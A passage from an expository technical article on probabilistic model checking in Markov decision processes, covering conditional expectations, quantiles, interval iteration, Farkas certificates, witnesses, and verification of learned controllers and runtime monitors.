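The average excludes failed runs. A run that has earned little would lower the average if it succeeded, so it is better to risk its failure, whereas a run that has earned 3 is worth completing safely. A memoryless scheduler cannot treat these runs differently because both are in the same state.

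The scheduler only has to count the accumulated reward up to a bound. Let θ = 1.222 be the best conditional expectation. A run that stops with reward w contributes w − θ. If it continues once more and then stops, it contributes (w + 1 − θ)/2 on average. Stopping is at least as good once w ≥ θ + 1 = 2.222, which means from w = 3 onwards. The same reasoning works for any MDP with non-negative rewards. The more reward a run has accumulated, the more is lost if it misses the goal, while the expected additional reward stays bounded. Beyond some amount, called the saturation point, the scheduler should maximise the probability of reaching the goal, which it can do without a counter.

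With conditional rewards, the best choice in a state also depends on parts of the model that are unreachable from there. If the first branch gave a reward of 0 instead of 1, the scheduler should continue only twice on the second branch, although no run can get from the second branch to the first. The state-by-state equations for ordinary expected rewards therefore no longer work.

Baier and colleagues proved that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the maximal conditional expectation is finite. Deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, even for acyclic MDPs. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. The group's algorithm computes the maximum and an optimal scheduler in exponential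 time. For conditional probabilities on acyclic MDPs, the corresponding threshold test takes linear time.

### Negative weights and the Skolem problem

The saturation point exists because the accumulated reward never falls. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, as when a battery both drains and recharges, the total may rise and fall indefinitely. Piribauer and Baier (2019) showed in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* that an optimal scheduler may then need an unbounded counter.

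The best value can also be irrational. In one example, each round adds 1 to the total or subtracts 2 from it, with probability 1/2 each, and the scheduler may end the game after any round. The probability p of ever being 1 ahead satisfies p = 1/2 + p³/2, because after a loss of 2 the total has to climb three steps. The solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. A scheduler that waits until it is k ahead succeeds with probability pᵏ. If runs that never get there count as 0, its expected total is k · pᵏ, which is largest for k = 2, at about 0.764. In a variant where half of all runs go straight to the goal with weight 0, the best conditional expectation is 3/(3 + √5) ≈ 0.573.

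A linear program with rational coefficients has a rational optimum, so it cannot compute such values exactly. Piribauer and Baier instead approximate them to any chosen accuracy, in time exponential in the size of the MDP.

Approximating the optimum does not settle whether it exceeds a given threshold if the two happen to be equal. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, related this threshold question to two problems in number theory. Both concern linear recurrence sequences, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence ever contains a zero, and the Positivity problem is to decide whether it ever becomes negative. Piribauer and Baier encode such sequences in MDPs with integer weights, so an algorithm for the threshold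 question would also solve the Positivity problem. It would therefore solve the Skolem problem, which reduces to Positivity and has been open for almost a century. This does not prove that the threshold question is undecidable.

The Skolem problem was still open in November 2026, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026). Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, settled the remaining cases in which each term depends on the previous four, but nobody has an algorithm for five. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, proposed an explicit bound beyond which no zero should occur, except in sequences that need separate but routine treatment. If the bound is right, a program can check all terms up to it. They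 showed that the bound follows from an unproved, strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture on the gaps between primes.

### Quantiles

Baier began working on quantiles in a joint project with the operating-systems group in Dresden, whose members wanted to fix a probability and compute the budget needed to reach it. In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, Ummels and Baier (2013) give the example of a platform that has to complete a list of tasks. The quantile is the smallest initial energy budget that lets the platform complete them with probability above 0.98, even under the worst scheduler.

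The computation goes through the budgets in increasing order. Let x(s, b) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s with a remaining budget of b. In the goal it is 1, and elsewhere

x(s, b) = max over affordable actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, b − C(s, a)),

with the value 0 if no action is affordable. The quantile is the first b for which x reaches the required probability. If some actions are free, the values for one budget depend on each other, and a linear program solves them together.

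For the retry model, where a light attempt costs 2 and a heavy one 5, the recursion is x(b) = max{0.5 + 0.5 · x(b − 2), 0.8 + 0.2 · x(b − 5)}, which gives:

| Budget | Highest probability of success | Best first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | light |
| 4 | 0.75 | light |
| 5 | 0.8 | heavy |
| 6 | 0.875 | light |
| 7 | 0.9 | either |
| 8 | 0.9375 | light |
| 9 | 0.95 | either |

A success probability of 0.9 therefore needs a budget of 7, enough for one light and one heavy attempt. Using only light attempts takes the fewest units on average, but a budget of 7 allows only three of them, at least one of which succeeds with probability 0.875, so that scheduler needs a budget of 8. The order of the light and heavy attempts doesn't affect the probability of success, but starting with the light one uses 4.5 units on average instead of 5.4.

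These budgets assume the best scheduler. If the 0.9 bound has to hold for every scheduler, the recursion takes the minimum and also allows attempts that exceed the budget, which count as failures. The required budget is then 11, because a bad scheduler may choose a heavy attempt when too few units remain for it.

The search needs a stopping point, since no budget is enough if the required probability is too high. Ummels and Baier first compute the highest probability q of reaching the goal with unlimited resources. If the required probability p is below q, they prove that the quantile is at most k · n · c · mⁿ, where n is the number of states, c the largest reward in a state, m the largest denominator of a transition probability, and k grows with the logarithm of 1/(q − p). Both this bound and the algorithm's worst-case running time are exponential in n. For Markov chains, they reduce the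 running time to a polynomial in the size of the model and the largest reward. If the goal must be reached with probability 1, or merely with positive probability, an algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path method finds the quantile in polynomial time.

The conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, combines quantiles and conditional expectations by averaging over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. In the retry model with only light attempts, the average cost is 4 over all runs and 10.5 over the tenth of runs with the highest cost. Piribauer and Baier showed in 2020 how to optimise this measure in exponential time for accumulated non-negative rewards. With integer weights, its threshold problem is again at least as hard as the Skolem problem.

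## Checking the answers and applying them to learning-based systems

Value iteration can stop far from the true value even in a small model. Suppose a system reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays in the same state. Reaching the goal and failing are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and repeatedly applies x → 0.001 + 0.998x, which gives 0.001 and then 0.001998. The second change is 0.000998, so a program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 reports about 0.002.

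A smaller threshold doesn't remove the problem. In this example the remaining error is always about 500 times the last change, so a threshold of one in a million still leaves an error of about 0.0005. This factor differs between models, and the user normally doesn't know it.

Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege pointed out this weakness in 2014. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), by Baier, Joachim Klein, Linda Leuschner, David Parker and Sascha Wunderlich, reports that three widely used tools failed on a simple example from Haddad and Monmege. For a model with 41 states and a true value of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC returned 0. In a more realistic model of a program's error handler, value iteration gave 0.329, but the correct probability is about 0.687.

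### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second iteration from above. In the example, this second sequence starts at 1 and continues with 0.999 and 0.998002. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can safely stop once they are close together. The gap falls below 0.001 after 3,451 rounds.

The upper sequence can get stuck if a scheduler can stay in part of the model forever. In the waiting example, where x = max{x, 0.3}, an iteration that starts at 1 stays at 1. The algorithm therefore first merges each end component into a single state and drops the actions that stay inside it.

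Probabilities have the obvious upper bound 1, but expected costs have no such bound, and this is the gap that Baier and colleagues filled. They use the fact that the expected number of visits to a state is the probability of ever reaching it, divided by the probability of never returning to it. From the structure of the model they compute a safe lower limit for the probability of not returning, which limits the visits and hence the cost. In the retry model, every attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.5, so a sender makes at most two attempts on average. Each costs at most 5, so the upper sequence can start at 10:

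| Round | Highest expected cost, from below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.28 |

The true value is 6.25. The method assumes that every scheduler reaches the goal with probability 1.

The group then checked how often the usual stopping rule goes wrong on 294 combinations of models and requirements from PRISM's benchmark suite. With a threshold of one in a million, 67 results were off by more than that, and two were off by more than 0.001. The largest error was in the expected number of steps in a consensus protocol, which is exactly 3,267. With a stopping rule based on relative changes, value iteration returned 3,262.69 and interval iteration 3,267.002. Most results from the usual rule would have been good enough in practice, but a user could not tell which ones. Interval iteration usually took only modestly longer, and the largest relative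 increases occurred on problems that had taken less than a second.

Rounding remains a separate source of error because it can push a computed bound past the true value. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) prevent this by controlling the direction of rounding. They verified their program in Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, and it is about as fast as the leading unverified tools.

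### Certificates

One can check each answer instead of verifying the whole program. In the opening example, 0.5 is confirmed by the equation 0.5 = 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.5, however the program found it. The wrong answer 0.002 fails this check because the right-hand side comes to 0.002996.

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, turned this idea into certificates for MDPs. They assume that the model has two final states, "goal" and "fail", and that every scheduler ends up in one of them with probability 1. A certificate assigns a number z(s) to each other state, or a number y(s, a) ≥ 0 to each action in each of these states. The sums below leave out the final states, and s₀ is the start:

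| Claim about the probability of reaching the goal | Inequalities to check |
|---|---|
| At least λ under every scheduler | z(s) ≤ P(s, a, goal) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · z(t) for all s and a, and z(s₀) ≥ λ |
| At most λ under every scheduler | z(s) ≥ P(s, a, goal) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · z(t) for all s and a, and z(s₀) ≤ λ |
| At least λ under some scheduler | Σₐ y(s, a) ≤ [s = s₀] + Σₜ,ₐ y(t, a) · P(t, a, s) for all s, and Σₛ,ₐ y(s, a) · P(s, a, goal) ≥ λ |
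| At most λ under some scheduler | Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ [s = s₀] + Σₜ,ₐ y(t, a) · P(t, a, s) for all s, and Σₛ,ₐ y(s, a) · P(s, a, goal) ≤ λ |

The term [s = s₀] is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others.

Applying its inequality n times shows why z proves a lower bound. The value z(s₀) is at most the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, plus a remainder from runs still under way. The remainder tends to 0 because every run eventually ends. Without that assumption, the test can accept a false claim. In the waiting example, z = 0.3 satisfies both inequalities, z ≤ z and z ≤ 0.3, so the test accepts 0.3 as a lower bound for every scheduler, even though a scheduler that always waits never reaches the goal.

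The value y(s, a) can stand for the average number of times a scheduler chooses action a in state s. In the opening example, the chain spends an average of 500 steps in its only non-final state, and each step has a 0.001 chance of reaching the goal, so the probability of reaching it is 0.5. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such certificates exist. If no z proves that every scheduler reaches the goal with probability below λ, then some y proves that at least one scheduler reaches it with probability at least λ.

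### Small parts that prove the bound

A certificate shows that a bound holds, but an engineer can't learn much from thousands of numbers. Suppose a run takes one of three branches with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each branch leads to a failure with probability 0.9. The first branch is enough to prove that the probability of failure is at least 0.6, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The certificate has the value 0.63 at the start, 0.9 on the first branch and 0 on the other two.

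Funke and colleagues proved that any certificate for a lower bound gives a part of the model, called a witness, that still meets the bound. The witness keeps only the states where the certificate is not 0, and every transition to a deleted state goes instead to "fail", the final state for runs that miss the target. Deleting states can only lower the probability of reaching the target, so the full model meets the bound too. When the target is a system failure, a small witness shows which part of the system makes failures too likely.

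The decision version of finding the smallest witness is NP-complete even for Markov chains without cycles, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. The group therefore uses a heuristic that solves a linear program, then solves it again with a large penalty on entries that were small the first time, which pushes many of them to 0. On a file-transfer model with 15,875 states, the heuristic's running time did not depend on the required probability, whereas the older tool COMICS failed at some thresholds. The exact method exceeded its 30-minute limit on almost all the Markov-chain instances.

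### Several requirements at once

A controller often has to meet several requirements at once, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.9 and encountering an error with probability at most 0.2. Suppose one route always reaches the goal but has an error probability of 0.3, while another reaches it with probability 0.8 and has an error probability of 0.1. Neither route meets both requirements, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives exactly 0.9 and 0.2. Random choice is therefore necessary here, although it never helps with a single reachability probability.

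Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) present certificates for such combinations in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. In the example, the certificate is y = 0.5 for each route, and the user can confirm it by checking one inequality per requirement. A scheduler alone would be less convenient evidence, because the user would have to compute the probabilities in the resulting Markov chain. The paper also covers long-run average rewards and claims about all schedulers.

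A year later, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extended the work to temporal logic in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. The paper handles combinations such as "every request is served with probability above 0.9, and the probability of failure is below 0.01". Checking these requires computing the automaton product and the end components, and an error in either computation could make the result wrong. The paper therefore adds certificates for the division into end components and for the requirements that each component can satisfy. Baier and her colleagues argue that the work is needed because model checkers, like other complex software, have bugs, and because users need to understand why a system fails its specification. They note that the field has no canonical way to explain probabilistic results, and they propose small witnesses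 as a useful one.

### Certificates that allow many strategies

A controller that follows a single computed strategy has no alternative when a path is blocked. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, use one certificate to describe many acceptable strategies. A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player, the environment, which makes some of the choices and may act against the controller.

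In their example, a robot starts at one of two places with equal probability and must reach a factory with probability at least 0.75. The safe path always gets there, while the risky one leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.5. The certificate assigns each state an upper bound on the risk of getting stuck, which is 0.25 at the start and at both places, 1 in the stuck state and 0 at the factory. A strategy is acceptable if this bound never rises on average, whatever the environment does. At each place the condition is 0.25 ≥ 0.5 · p, where p is the probability of taking the risky path, so the robot may choose any p up to 0.5.

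The robot can check this condition at each place without considering its choices elsewhere, but the condition rules out some acceptable strategies. For example, always taking the risky path from one place and the safe path from the other also gives 0.75, but it violates the condition at the first place. A certificate that assigns 0.5 to one place and 0 to the other would allow this strategy.

The robot must also maintain the machines again and again and may enter a radiation area only finitely often. Risk bounds don't cover such requirements, so the paper combines the bounds with rules about which actions the robot must keep choosing and which it must eventually stop. Every strategy that follows both parts of the certificate meets the whole requirement with the stated probability.

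The case study has a robot and a human on a grid with puddles where the robot can get stuck. It starts from a strategy with a success probability of about 0.86 and uses a certificate computed for the same probability. At each step, the simulated robot received a random wear value for each available action and chose among the permitted actions to keep wear low. Over 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, total wear was 40% lower than with the fixed strategy, and a lower required probability reduced it further. The fixed strategy ignored wear, so the comparison shows the benefit of adapting but not an advantage over other adaptive methods. On test models with up to 34,645 states, computing a certificate took from a few seconds to about a minute, excluding the search for the initial strategy.

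### Learned controllers

The initial strategy in the grid study came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. After training, the learned controller is a scheduler, so fixing it in an MDP gives a Markov chain that the standard algorithms can check. In a game, fixing the controller leaves the environment's choices open, so the result is an MDP. Baier and colleagues computed the lowest success probability of their learned strategy over everything the human could do.

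This guarantee covers the controller as it is, including its mistakes, but only if the controller has stopped learning and bases its choices on information in the model. If a neural network reacts to camera images, the model must also describe which images occur in which states. Fixing a scheduler is a standard construction, but its use with certificates in this study is the work of Baier's group. The authors also plan to use the certificates for shielding, which blocks a learning program's unsafe actions as it runs. They note that an existing shield for comparable requirements gives no guaranteed probability.

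### Learned probabilities

Often nobody knows the transition probabilities, so a program has to estimate them from observed steps. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether such samples are enough to prove that a fixed controller reaches its target with probability 1. Their certificate assigns each state s a non-negative number V(s), which must fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the run reaches the target. For a sender that makes only light attempts, V = 2 works, because the average after one attempt is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

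They proved that sampling alone isn't enough. If the only way to the target has a probability of one in a million per step, a program needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of observing it. At one in a billion, it needs about three billion, and if the probability is unknown, there is no way to determine when to stop sampling.

The problem can be solved given a lower bound p on all non-zero transition probabilities. The program estimates the model and uses the expected number of steps to the target as V. The certificate also holds for the real system if B · η < 1, where B is the largest of these values and η is the total error of the estimated probabilities. Enough samples ensure this with any chosen confidence below 100%, provided the controller reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

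The condition is stricter than necessary. For the light attempts, B = 2, so the theorem covers true success probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, although V = 2 is a valid certificate for any success probability above 0. In tests on seven models with altered probabilities, the certificate always remained valid, but the condition failed in three. The required accuracy also grows exponentially with the distance to the target. With p = 0.1 and a distance of ten steps, the proof requires a total error below one in 200 trillion. The work is not Baier's, but it cites the certificates of Funke, Jantsch and Baier as the counterpart for reachability bounds in known models.

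### Monitors and predictors

A runtime monitor computes the probability of a dangerous event given what it has observed so far. Suppose 1% of components are worn, and a sensor raises an alarm for 90% of worn components and 5% of sound ones. After an alarm, the probability of wear is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If tests show only that the false-alarm rate lies between 2% and 10%, the monitor can treat the rate as a nondeterministic choice in an MDP. The probability of wear then lies between 8% and 31%.

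The result is a bound on the risk for every choice in the model, provided the model describes the system and its sensors correctly. Češka and colleagues list monitoring with learned probabilities as one use of their faster algorithm, which replaces the reset method of Baier's group.

With Florian Funke, Jakob Piribauer and Robin Ziemek, Baier has also studied how well reaching a set of states predicts a later effect. *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) treats the set as a possible cause and evaluates it like a predictor that gives a warning whenever a run enters it. Its precision is the share of warnings that the effect follows, and its recall is the share of effects that had a warning. If 10% of runs trigger a warning, 8% end in failure and 6% do both, the precision is 0.6 and the recall is 0.75. In an MDP both depend on the scheduler, so the paper uses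 the worst case. The lowest recall is a minimal conditional probability, a quantity that Baier's group showed how to compute in 2014. A follow-up, *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022), looks for the best causes by measures such as the f-score, which combines precision and recall and is 0.67 in the example. These predictors are sets of states in a known model, so the results don't apply directly to a predictor trained on data.

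### Wrong models and large models

The main objection to all these guarantees is that a proof about a model doesn't apply to a system that behaves differently. If the real failure probability in the opening example is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the probability of reaching the goal is 1/3. The certificate for 0.5 still passes every check because the checks also use 0.001.

Baier and colleagues give several reasons for using games with chance: "learned models are imperfect", physical environments are uncertain, and agents are unpredictable. One reply to the objection is therefore to build the uncertainty into the model. If the probability of reaching the goal in one step is only known to lie between 0.0009 and 0.0011, the overall probability lies between 0.474 and 0.524. If data support the first range with 95% confidence, they support the second with the same confidence.

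Probability ranges only help when the model's numbers are wrong. If the model leaves out a possible event, such as a person entering a closed area, ranges for the other probabilities can't make up for it. A modeller can add such events as choices of the environment, but only the ones they think of. Adding them weakens the guarantee but lets it cover more situations.

The number of states is a separate difficulty. A robot with 20 sensors that each have ten possible readings has 10²⁰ combinations of readings, far too many for a certificate that lists a number for every state. Merging equivalent states helps if there are enough of them. Other researchers write the certificate as a formula, which can cover infinitely many states. Akshay and colleagues describe methods in which a neural network generates a candidate certificate and a separate program searches for states that violate its inequalities.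 An exhaustive search would catch any error in the candidate, but searching such a large space is difficult, and these methods also assume that the transition probabilities are known.
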